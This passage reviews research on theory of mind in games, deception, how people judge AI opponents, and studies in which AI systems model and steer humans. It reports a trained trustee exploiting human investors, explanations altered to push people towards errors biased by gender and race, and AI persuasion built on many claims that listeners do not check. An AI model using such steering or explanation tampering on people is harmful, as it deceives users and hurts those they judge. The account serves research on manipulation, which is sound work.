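De Weerd and his co-workers saw that this limit might come from having only three moves, so they included a version with five. Each move still loses to exactly one other, so the reasoning returns to its starting point after five steps. In another version with five moves, each move loses to two others, which makes an opponent harder to predict. In the fourth game, Limited Bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and uses one per round. The higher token wins, and players can't use a token twice,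 so they have to plan ahead.

In all four games, first-order and second-order agents clearly beat opponents with less theory of mind, while moving to third order added little. The small number of moves in rock-paper-scissors can't fully explain this pattern, because it also appeared in the larger games. A deeper reasoner also needs some regularity in its opponent's play to exploit. In each of these games, a player who chooses at random among the available moves breaks even on average against any opponent, however deeply that opponent reasons.

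A second layer of theory of mind can help more than the first. In *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017), agents negotiated without full information about each other. First-order theory of mind helped them only a little, but second-order theory of mind helped a great deal, because it let them consider how their own offers revealed their interests to the other side. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), by the same researchers, describes an earlier negotiation game in which both orders helped and orders above the second added less.

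How much a layer of reasoning helps also depends on how quickly the situation changes. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), two agents made competing offers to trade coloured chips with a third. Players used the chips to move across a board of coloured tiles towards their goals. When the board and goals stayed the same every game, theory of mind helped little, because an agent could learn which offers the third player accepted. When the board, chips and goals changed every game, past results were a poor guide, and agents that reasoned about what the others wanted scored higher.

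A dealer who sells the same model to similar customers every week is close to the first case. He may do very well just by remembering which offers worked, without thinking about any customer's mind. Theory of mind should help him more when a customer has an unusual trade-in and a complicated reason for wanting the car by Friday.

The small value of third-order reasoning seems to conflict with the zero-sum game above, where a depth-2 column player, which is third-order in de Weerd's terms, beat a depth-1 opponent. A likely reason is that each of Alon and colleagues' agents assumes its opponent is exactly one layer below it, and the column player's assumption was correct in that match-up. In the 2022 negotiation game, the agents didn't know how deeply the others could reason. An extra layer that helps against only one kind of opponent is less useful to an agent that must first find out whether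 it is facing that kind.

### When deception pays for the thinking it takes

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models evolution in a large population where deeper reasoning also reduces fitness. Each individual has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two individuals of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it knows the other's preferences perfectly and can make the other believe anything about its own intentions. If it fails, each sees the other's preferences.

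In this model, deception is worthwhile only if the gain from it, multiplied by the chance that it works, exceeds the cost of the extra sophistication. Suppose individuals one level above the minimum bear a cost of 1 unit and deceive the least sophisticated individuals a quarter of the time, while those two levels above bear a cost of 1.5 units and deceive them half the time. The cost per successful deception is then 4 units at the first level and 3 at the second. Heller and Mohlin call the lower figure the effective cost of deception.

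Suppose everyone cooperates in the way that gives the highest total payoff, and the effective cost of deception is 3. If an individual could gain 2 by exploiting a cooperator, deceivers do worse than everyone else and cooperation survives. If they could gain 4, deceivers would spread. Heller and Mohlin prove that, with mild restrictions on the game, such cooperation is stable exactly when the gain from breaking it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, every outcome has the same total payoff. In the model, these games can have a stable mixture of levels, where more sophisticated players win more but the cost of thinking cancels out their advantage.

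The model assumes that sophistication gives someone a chance of deceiving others, but it doesn't explain how the deception works. It can still help explain why a large dealership might have more to gain from deception than a private seller. If software that predicts customers' reactions costs $50,000 and the dealership uses it on 5,000 customers, it pays $10 per customer. If it succeeds with one in ten, each success costs $100. A retired man selling one car would have to predict the buyer's reactions himself, and he would benefit from only one sale.

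### Can a shallow reasoner understand a deeper one?

Alon and colleagues state that a shallower agent is formally unable to infer a deeper agent's intentions correctly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi claim more cautiously that such an agent could fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Both connect the limit to self-reference. To predict an opponent who is modelling her, a player has to model his model of her, which includes her attempt to model him.

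A game shows why perfect prediction can't work in both directions. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If each could predict the other perfectly, both would win every round, but the rules allow only one winner. If they were computer programs that each predicted the other by running it, neither would ever finish.

This argument rules out perfect prediction by both sides at once, but it doesn't show that the shallower side must always be wrong about the deeper one. In Alon and colleagues' hierarchy, the shallower side is always wrong by definition, because a depth-0 agent's list contains only depth −1 agents. Anyone who can add to the list isn't bound by it in the same way.

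Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP also allows "subintentional" models, which predict another agent's actions without modelling its mind, for instance from how often it has chosen each action in the past. A receiver that had played the ultimatum game many times could learn that a generous first offer tends to come before a run of poor ones, without needing to know why. But a sender that noticed that the receiver had adapted could switch to a different trick.

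People are also more flexible than agents with a fixed depth of reasoning. The undergraduates who chose lower numbers against graduate students were allowing for opponents who reasoned further than they did, even if they didn't know exactly how much further. And a person can notice that something is wrong without understanding it. The receiver expected an average offer of 0.5 but got 0.1 for eleven rounds, and Alon and colleagues base a defence on this kind of mismatch.

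### Predicting the result without the moves

A novice playing a strong chess engine can't predict its moves. If she could, she could play equally good moves herself. But she can predict with great confidence that she will lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, made this argument in a series of essays in 2008. Someone who believes a player is much stronger than they are expects a certain kind of result without knowing how the player will bring it about.

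Under the standard Elo formula for chess ratings, a player rated 400 points above her opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points above is expected to score about 99%. The calculation uses only the two ratings, which come from past results, so it doesn't require knowing how either player thinks.

A prediction of this kind requires knowing what the stronger party is trying to achieve. In chess, everyone knows that the engine is playing to win, but a car buyer often can't be so sure what the person helping her wants. Suppose, as before, that she would pay up to $9,500 and the seller would accept $8,000. She should expect to pay close to $9,500 if a far more skilful negotiator is working for the seller, and close to $8,000 if that negotiator is working for her. If she knows only that the negotiator is far more skilful, she can predict that the price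 will probably end up near one end of the range, but not which end.

The rules also limit what superior skill can achieve. In noughts and crosses, a child who has memorised how to avoid losing will draw against any opponent, even one that can calculate every possible game. A buyer who can walk away never has to pay more than $9,500, however well the dealer predicts her, unless he can change her mind about what the car is worth.

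## What people assume about a machine on the other side

The simulated receiver in the ultimatum game went wrong because its list of possible senders left out the real one. A person facing a machine has to make such a list herself, often with no experience of that machine. A car buyer typing a question to a dealership's chatbot will act differently if she expects something like a salesman, who has moods and wants people to like him, than if she expects something like a chess engine, which calculates and never makes mistakes.

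### Habit and belief

People can treat a machine as a mind without thinking about it. In a 2000 review, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people unthinkingly apply social rules, such as returning a favour, to computers. Researchers call this the computers-are-social-actors account. In one of the experiments behind it, people were polite to a computer they had worked with, even though few adults would say that a computer cares how it is rated. They rated it more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked.

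Nass and Moon kept this habit separate from anthropomorphism, which is a considered belief that a machine has human characteristics. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2007 theory by Nicholas Epley and two co-workers about when people form such beliefs. According to the theory, people anthropomorphise when their knowledge of humans comes to mind, when they want to understand the thing in front of them, and when they want company. The first condition resembles projection, since people fall back on the kind of mind they know best. A chatbot brings humans to mind simply by answering in sentences. If it refuses the buyer a discount and she wonders why, she meets the second condition too.

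People can treat a machine as a mind out of belief or out of habit, and the two call for different corrections. Telling the buyer that the chatbot has no feelings may change her belief without changing her habit, because she can thank the chatbot while being quite sure that it feels nothing.

### How much mind people see in chatbots

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) measured anthropomorphism over three weeks. The researchers recruited 183 people online and randomly assigned them to spend ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Of the 155 who finished, 78 were in the chatbot group. They rated 22 statements, such as that Replika is conscious of itself.

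People who said on the first day that they wanted someone to talk to, company or support later saw more human qualities in the chatbot. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both measures put people in exactly the same order. Loneliness on the first day was almost unrelated to how human the chatbot later seemed (0.03). This fits Epley's third condition if that condition is about wanting company rather than lacking it.

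People who saw more human qualities in the chatbot also reported that it had a larger effect on their dealings with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52). But the same people supplied both ratings, so part of the correlation may come from a general tendency to give strong answers. There is some reason to suspect this, because people in the word-game group who attributed more mental states to their games also reported larger effects on their relationships (0.33). On a separate questionnaire about social health, Guingrich and Graziano found no relation with anthropomorphism in either group.

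Yan and colleagues studied how conversations lead users to attribute a mind to an AI assistant, but they used language models to play the users. They ran 23,400 simulated conversations, gave each simulated user at most one extra characteristic, and counted the messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking what it thought. Describing the user as anxious about attachment raised the share of such messages by 13.4 percentage points, and describing the user as lacking company raised it by 10.2. Describing the user as either new to AI or very experienced with it raised the share a little. These results reflect how models act out a description of a person, and they varied with the model playing the user. Yan and colleagues offer them as hypotheses to test on people.

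Neither study measured whether seeing a mind in a machine makes people rely on it. Yan and colleagues cite one study in which people who saw a mind in a system trusted it more, and another in which a greeting that signalled competence was enough to increase reliance. Competence may matter more than humanness. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer an AI to a human only when they think it is more capable and feel no need for personal treatment. A trait that increases mind attribution also doesn't necessarily increase trust. Attachment anxiety produced the largest increase in mind attribution in the simulation, but an earlier study found that real people with more of it trust AI less.

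### Guessing against ChatGPT and Claude

The guessing game shows what people expect of a machine's reasoning. Barak and Costa-Gomes found the lower guesses against language models, mentioned earlier, in an April 2024 experiment with students recruited outside the economics department. The students played for a £3 prize by trying to guess the usual two-thirds of the average, first against two fellow students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

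The average number chosen fell from 29 to 23 because half of the 72 students chose lower numbers against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% chose higher ones, by about 7 points. The number of students who chose 0 rose from 3 (4.2%) to 11 (15.3%). Without the zeros, the average fell only from 30.5 to 27.2.

Six of the eleven who chose 0 against the models said the models could reason their way to 0. Four said the models would cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, a reason Barak and Costa-Gomes had not expected. This is an odd expectation, because the prize is £3 however the players divide it, and they would also share it equally if they all chose 25. The instructions described the opponents as "advanced language models", which may have encouraged the belief in the models' reasoning.

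Some of the drop may also come from practice, because the games against people always came first. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was the first game played. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.153). The rise in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, remains but is of borderline significance (p = 0.066).

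Barak and Costa-Gomes report that about 36% of students with high strategic ability chose 0 against the models, compared with 10% of the rest. This comparison is shaky because the paper puts the high-ability group at 12 students in one place and at 17 in the statistical test. Seventeen is also the number who passed one of the three tests for membership, so the two groups may have been mixed up.

Barak and Costa-Gomes put the question to GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 two months before the experiment, and both answered 50 rather than 0. Claude's explanation was that 100 would be too high and 0 might be too low, so it chose the middle. GPT-3.5's explanation referred to the "centipede game", which is a different game.

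If a student chose x against two opponents at 50, the target was

2/3 × (50 + 50 + x)/3 = 22.2 + 0.22x.

The point halfway between her number, x, and 50 is 25 + 0.5x. This is always higher than the target, so the lower number was always nearer and any choice below 50 won the whole prize. A student who expected perfect reasoning and chose 0 won £3, as did one who expected the models to play like her classmates and chose 30, even if her expectation was wrong.

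The same arithmetic works for any number both models might have chosen. If two opponents give the same answer, any lower number beats them, so 0 always wins or ties. A student who thought two chatbots would answer alike had a good reason to choose 0, whatever she thought of their reasoning. The students gave different explanations, but choosing 0 doesn't by itself show that a student believed the machines were rational.

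### The same game with later models

Economists at HSE University in Moscow later tested newer models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In the game, the target was half the average (Shah, 2025, *AI models think humans are smarter than they actually are, study finds*). The human opponents ranged from first-year students to experienced scientists. According to *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Study* (SUFE, 2026), the models played as though people were more logical than they are and often lost by being "too smart". A player who reasons all the way to 0 among people who stop at 33 loses for the same reason.

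This seems to be part of a wider change. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites recent studies in which more capable models reasoned towards equilibrium and away from what people do. The students' assumption that their opponent would be highly logical was wrong for the models of early 2024 but fits these later ones better.

It could now also affect who wins. If both models choose 5, a student who chooses 23 faces a target of 7.3 and loses, while one who chooses 0 faces a target of 2.2 and wins. People's beliefs about two chatbots in April 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what they believe now, and an even poorer guide to how much such a belief hurts their results.

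### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

A rational machine and a fair-minded one should bargain very differently. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. Each refusal cut the value of a point by 40% for the first player and by 60% for the second.

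Two selfish players who reason backwards would agree at once. In the last stage, the first player could keep all 100 points, so the second player would have to offer her 60 in the middle stage, leaving himself 40. Those 40 points would be worth only 16 to him at the start, so the first player should open by offering about 16.

When GPT-5.4 went first against a person and its own points benefited nobody, it opened with 40 in 128 of 130 games. Before the bargaining began, participants overestimated how much it would offer, so they evidently didn't expect it to be selfish and calculating.

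When people went first, they offered 41.7 points on average to a person and 38.2 to the AI. Nobody received the points that went to the AI, so the only reason to offer it more was to avoid a refusal, and it accepted 83% of offers below 50. With a human opponent, fairness was another reason to offer more, so the lower offer to the AI may not reflect any belief about how it thinks.

People accepted offers below 50 about as often from the AI as from another person (86% and 85%). In the last five rounds, however, they were more willing to accept such offers from the AI, and they reported less anger and disappointment after bargaining with it. Fu and colleagues suggest that participants came to see a low offer from a person as a deliberate slight and one from the AI as less blameworthy. In a third group, where the AI's earnings could go to another participant, people accepted 98% of its low offers.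 They seem to have distinguished the machine from the person who might benefit from it. Each group had only 26 members, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

### Cooperating with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos ran an experiment from March to June 2026 in which 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 or another person. Participants who misjudged the machine could earn fewer points. In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate. They earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 37. Each match had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, for an expected length of five rounds.

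When the players couldn't exchange messages, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of matches and then mostly copied the other player's last move. The people cooperated in the first round 50–65% of the time, and Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of them followed a strategy of never cooperating. When cooperation broke down, the person defected first 99.6% of the time.

Against an opponent that cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move, a player who always cooperates can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points per match, while one who never cooperates can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. At 8 pence a point, the difference is £3.60 in a match that counts for payment.

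The experiment recorded people's choices but not their beliefs, so it can't show why they passed up this money. They may have expected GPT-5.2 to defect, or to tolerate being exploited. In earlier one-shot games that Anwar and Georgalos describe, people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Some players in the experiment may not have thought about the machine's reasoning at all. Marina Chugunova and Daniela Sele's review of 138 papers, which Anwar and Georgalos also cite, found that people mentalize less with machines and have weaker emotional responses to them.

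A short written conversation before the match raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 from 49% to 84%. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point more. When they chatted before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with one another, though this gap had faded by the last matches. The sessions without chat took place at a different university from the other AI sessions, which could explain part of the 35-point increase, but probably not all of it. No pairs of people played without chat, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the 49% rate was low because the partner was an AI or because there was no chat.

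### How machines respond to ordinary cues

People who think of machines as rational may assume that a web page's layout doesn't influence a machine. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested this in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, using a game where the player chooses one of several baskets. A table shows how much of each prize a basket contains, but the numbers are hidden at first and the player pays to reveal each one. A good player reveals the most informative numbers and stops when another isn't worth paying for.

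Cherep and colleagues gave the game to fourteen language models and compared them with people who had played it earlier. In some rounds they added a nudge, a feature of the display that steers a choice without removing any option. The table shows how often people and models followed each nudge.

| Nudge | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A basket offered as the default | 88% | 99–100% for six models |
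| A random basket suggested before the first choice | 35% | Higher for eight models |
| A random basket suggested after the first choice | 25% | 42–77% for many, but 13% and 7% for two |
| A highlighted row that was not the most informative | 57% | 83–100% for eight models |

Following a nudge is sometimes a good choice. The default basket was fairly good, so accepting it tended to raise earnings. People's earnings rose from 161 to 175 points when there was a default, and nearly all the models earned 175 to 179. These similar earnings hid a difference in how models and people chose. It showed when the suggestions were random, because following those brought no benefit on average. People still earned 171 to 174 points, while most models earned between 137 and 166.

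The strongest reasoning models, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did better, and in the main tests they didn't differ significantly from people in how often they followed nudges. But this depended on how much computation they used. With the least reasoning effort, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time, but with medium effort it did so less often than people. More effort costs more, and someone dealing with a company's AI agent usually can't see how much reasoning the company has paid for. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the models in the games above, are newer than the GPT-5 that Cherep and colleagues tested and may respond differently.

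### Errors in each direction

Someone who sees a machine as too human will expect it to change its behaviour when a person would. People cooperate more with a partner they will meet again than with a series of strangers. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), most of the small open models either cooperated a great deal in both situations or cooperated more when their partners kept changing. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) found that models did cooperate more when they could expect to meet again, but applied such rules more rigidly than people and adjusted less as a game developed. A car buyer sees a dealership's chatbot as too human if she expects it to give her a better price because she has been a loyal customer or has made it feel guilty. The Osaka participants may have made the same mistake when they predicted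 that GPT-5.4 would make a more generous offer than it did.

Someone who overestimates how rational a machine is will credit it with calculations it hasn't made. The students who expected GPT-3.5 to reason its way to 0 lost nothing by doing this, but in a negotiation it can cost money. Fu and colleagues cite experiments with imagined purchases, in which Shen and Jin found that people adjusted their counteroffers less against an algorithm because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. A buyer who assumes that a chatbot's price of $9,000 already reflects everything known about the car has less reason to mention the gearbox.

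The players who never cooperated with GPT-5.2 don't fit neatly into either group. If they thought it would never retaliate, they saw it as neither a person nor a careful strategist, since both would respond to being exploited. An experimenter could check this by asking players, before each match, what they expect the machine to do if they defect.

One person can also make both kinds of error about the same machine. Suppose the buyer sends an AI agent to the dealership's website, where the order form has a $600 warranty already selected. If the agent comes back with the warranty and a friendly note, she may take the note as a sign that it cares about her interests and assume it chose the warranty after a thorough comparison, when it may only have accepted the default.

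## What happened when people faced systems that model or persuade them

A buyer who misjudges a dealership's chatbot has more to lose if the chatbot has an accurate model of her. Experimenters have built such models from records of human choices and used them to steer people, both for and against their interests.

### A network that learns to steer

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a small neural network to imitate people, using records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. At each step, the network took in what a person had just done and seen, and gave a probability for each possible next action. They then froze this imitator and trained a second network against it by trial and error. The second network controlled part of the task, such as which choices paid off, and scored points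 whenever the imitator did what the experimenters wanted. Training the second network on real people would have been impractical because it needed so many practice games.

In the choice task, people picked one of two squares 100 times and saw a smiley or a sad face after each pick. Each smiley earned them a cent. Before each pick, the steering network set which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, and it was meant to make people prefer one square, the target.

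The imitator was trained on data from 484 people. When 157 new people played against the steering network, they chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares held the same number of rewards. During the game, the imitator combined its general model of people with a running record of each player's choices, and the steering network used the imitator's internal state to decide the next rewards.

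In simulated games, the network began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the player had settled on it, the network assigned rewards to the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. It also rewarded the target only occasionally, because players stayed with a square that had often rewarded them earlier. Players who tried the other square and got nothing tended to return to the target on the next pick, so the network then assigned another reward to the square they had just left.

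These tactics depended on what the network had learned to steer. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates each option's value and updates the estimate after every result. That version got Q-learning to choose the target 73% of the time, but it got the model that imitated people to do so only 58% of the time. The version trained on people got Q-learning to choose the target 55% of the time.

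A later competition also suggests that the quality of the model matters. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes how academic teams designed reward schedules to bias people's choices, using either mathematical models or psychological principles. More than 3,000 people took part, according to Technion UK (2025). The best schedule, which beat those built on Q-learning and on intuition, came from CATIE, a model by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev that combines several tendencies, including inertia and exploration.

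The players in the choice task were influenced more than they were harmed, because someone who always picked the target would have earned the same 25 cents as someone who always picked the other square.

### Errors and trust

The second task tested whether people could hold back a response. They saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for every shape except a rare kind, which made up one in ten. This time, the steering network could only change the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the person playing. It had learned from a model that imitated 770 earlier players.

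The 139 people who saw the rearranged order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. People in the earlier group had made more mistakes on the rare shapes late in the task, so the network moved more of these shapes towards the end. It still spread them out, because a long run of them would have made people more alert. The increase was small, about two errors in 350 trials, but the network caused it using only a model of the average player.

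The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor had 20 units and could send any number of them to the trustee, which received three times as much and returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of that amount. Among 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random, investors generally sent more after getting a larger share back. The steering network, now playing the trustee, could use this tendency to encourage investment.

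Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people playing as investors. It made high repayments at first, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a random trustee, at the investors' expense. Alon's simulated sender also opened generously before exploiting its partner, but here the investors were people, who earned a cent for each unit.

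The experimenters trained another trustee to make the two sides' total earnings as equal as possible and tested it on 155 people. If an investor sends 10 of her 20 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third of that leaves both sides with 20. But if she sends only 4, she keeps 16 and the trustee receives 12, so it earns less than she does even if it returns nothing. The fair trustee therefore also made generous repayments early on to persuade cautious investors to send more. It ended with a smaller gap in earnings than either the random or the profit-seeking trustee. Both trained trustees relied on the same model of people, and the goal the experimenters chose determined whether that model was used against the investors or to equalise earnings.

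Dezfouli and colleagues did all this with simple imitators of people, which had only 3 to 10 units in their recurrent layer, the part that carries information from one step to the next. The steering worked less well on people than on the imitators. In the choice task, the imitator chose the target 76% of the time and people 70%. One possible reason is that the people tested differed from those in the training records. Another is that steering pushes people into situations the records don't cover, where the imitator has to extrapolate.

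People also differ in how easily such a system can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted even smaller networks to behaviour in the choice and response tasks and found that people's prior tendencies predicted their susceptibility (correlation −0.60). The 36% or so who resisted had shown almost no initial preference for either option.

Dezfouli called the work theoretical in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency that led it. The participants had little money at stake, few options, and no way to leave for another dealer. A dealership's software could still use the same method if it had records of what earlier buyers did after each offer.

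### Explanations altered to fit the reader

Software that advises people controls how it explains its advice, even though it may have no control over their rewards. Li and Yin (2024) tested whether modeling people's behavior could make such explanations more influential, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Some participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Others judged whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. An AI recommended an answer and scored how much each feature of the case had supposedly contributed to it.

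Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 272 people across the four tasks, then trained a small network to predict a decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The network was right 65–79% of the time, depending on the task. Li and Yin then adjusted the explanation's scores until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The recommendation stayed the same, and the altered scores still had to add up in its favour.

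Suppose the AI predicts an income below $50,000 and gives education a score of +2, working hours −3 and occupation −3, for a total of −4. A program could change the scores to +1, −6 and +1. The total is still −4, but working hours are now the only factor with a negative score. People who find short hours a convincing sign of low income will be more likely to accept the recommendation.

In the harmful version, Li and Yin tried to make people's errors fall unequally on different groups. In the income task, they pushed people towards high estimates for men and low ones for women, and in the reoffending task, towards predicting that black defendants would reoffend and white ones would not. Compared with ordinary explanations, the altered ones significantly increased the difference between groups in wrong "yes" answers in both tasks. In the task about biased text, they increased the difference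 in wrong "no" answers. The result for toxic text was borderline.

Li and Yin also used the same method to help people. They combined people's independent judgments with the AI's recommendations to estimate the right answer, then altered explanations to steer people towards it. This improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxic text task, where people given ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

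People rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or understandable than the ordinary ones, regardless of how Li and Yin had altered them. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. The ratings are indirect evidence of this, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with.

The main advantage here was a model of how people respond to explanations. It also depended on participants being unable to see how the AI had actually reached its recommendation. In real life, the harmful version would have hurt the women and defendants being judged, and the decision-maker might never have learned that anything was wrong.

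### Predicting choices and understanding beliefs

Each of these models covered a single task. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) set out to build one that predicts human behaviour across many psychological experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes how they further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on a collection of human choices called Psych-101. The resulting model, Centaur, was very good at predicting people's choices in the test part of that collection. After this training, its internal activity also corresponded more closely to patterns in human behaviour.

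Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* disputes that predicting people's choices amounts to explaining the mechanisms behind them. The dispute matters for psychology, but a system can steer people without sharing their mechanisms, as Dezfouli's ten-unit network showed. It does need to predict what they will do when someone is trying to influence them, and a good score on ordinary experiments doesn't guarantee that.

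Predicting a choice is also different from working out what someone believes and what follows from it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested the second ability in language models with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, after learning that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Other stories concern hidden flaws in second-hand goods.

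Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three human judges all found it valid. The table shows the percentage of right answers for five of the 21 models they tested. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Does the person know? | What will the person do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
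| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

All five models almost always correctly answered that the person didn't know, but often failed to use this when predicting or judging what she did. A score of 15% can't come from guessing. GPT-4o seems to have based its judgments of Mary on what the reader had been told, much as people affected by the curse of knowledge expect Vicki to look where the violin really is.

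The gap resembles the one in the director task, where people knew what the director could see but didn't use that knowledge to interpret her words. Reminders helped the models too. When Gu and colleagues added a model's own answer about Mary's knowledge to the question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% for predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% for judging it. GPT-4o reached 83% for behaviour but only 42% for judgment. Telling the models to think step by step helped much less, because they could reason at length without considering what the person knew.

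Newer models aren't necessarily better at this. GPT-5, the newest model in the table, did worse than o1-preview on both of the harder questions. The tests don't cover the models of 2026, but they do show that a chatbot that correctly tells a buyer what she does and doesn't know may still predict her next move badly, while a small network with no concept of belief predicts it well.

### Persuading people about policy

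Many sellers can try to change a buyer's mind, so they don't need to predict her next move exactly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. They did not learn which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

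The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. All but the randomly recruited online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 87 tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed at the same task. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI, reviewed how far they had shifted each listener's opinion, and saw what the AI would have written in their place.

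The table shows how far each group moved opinion, in points, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

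Coaching made the debaters slightly more persuasive, but the improvement was not statistically significant. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% in the human groups.

### A better reader or a faster writer

The AI could have won by understanding its listeners better or by telling them more. It wrote 294 words per message and began its reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To separate these explanations, Hackenburg and colleagues included a condition in which the AI replied after about 92 seconds with messages of about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, even though it had the same knowledge and could still adapt to what the listener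 said.

If the unrestricted AI had led mainly because it modeled the listener better, it should have kept some of that lead when it wrote less. The slowed AI even had longer conversations than the coached debaters, averaging 6.4 turns to their 4.7. Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7.

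Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to the number of checkable claims it made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved. When the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders didn't differ significantly.

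The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, from roughly three to four and a half. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters must have had some compensating strength, which may have included a better sense of what would move the person they were talking to.

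The experiments did not directly test whether tailoring messages to a person's traits makes them more persuasive, and earlier results conflict. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), an earlier study by Hackenburg and co-workers found only small effects of personalisation and larger effects of factual detail. Matz and co-workers, however, found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. The evidence therefore suggests that the AI's lead in these conversations came from giving more information, though modelling the listener may still help in others.

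This lead came from the AI's far greater capacity to find and write down arguments in the time available. Knowing more facts helped only when it could deliver them quickly. A listener had about 14 minutes for 37 claims, and checking them at two minutes each would have taken well over an hour. People seem to have taken many of the claims at face value, which fits the truth default. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to how much people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot.

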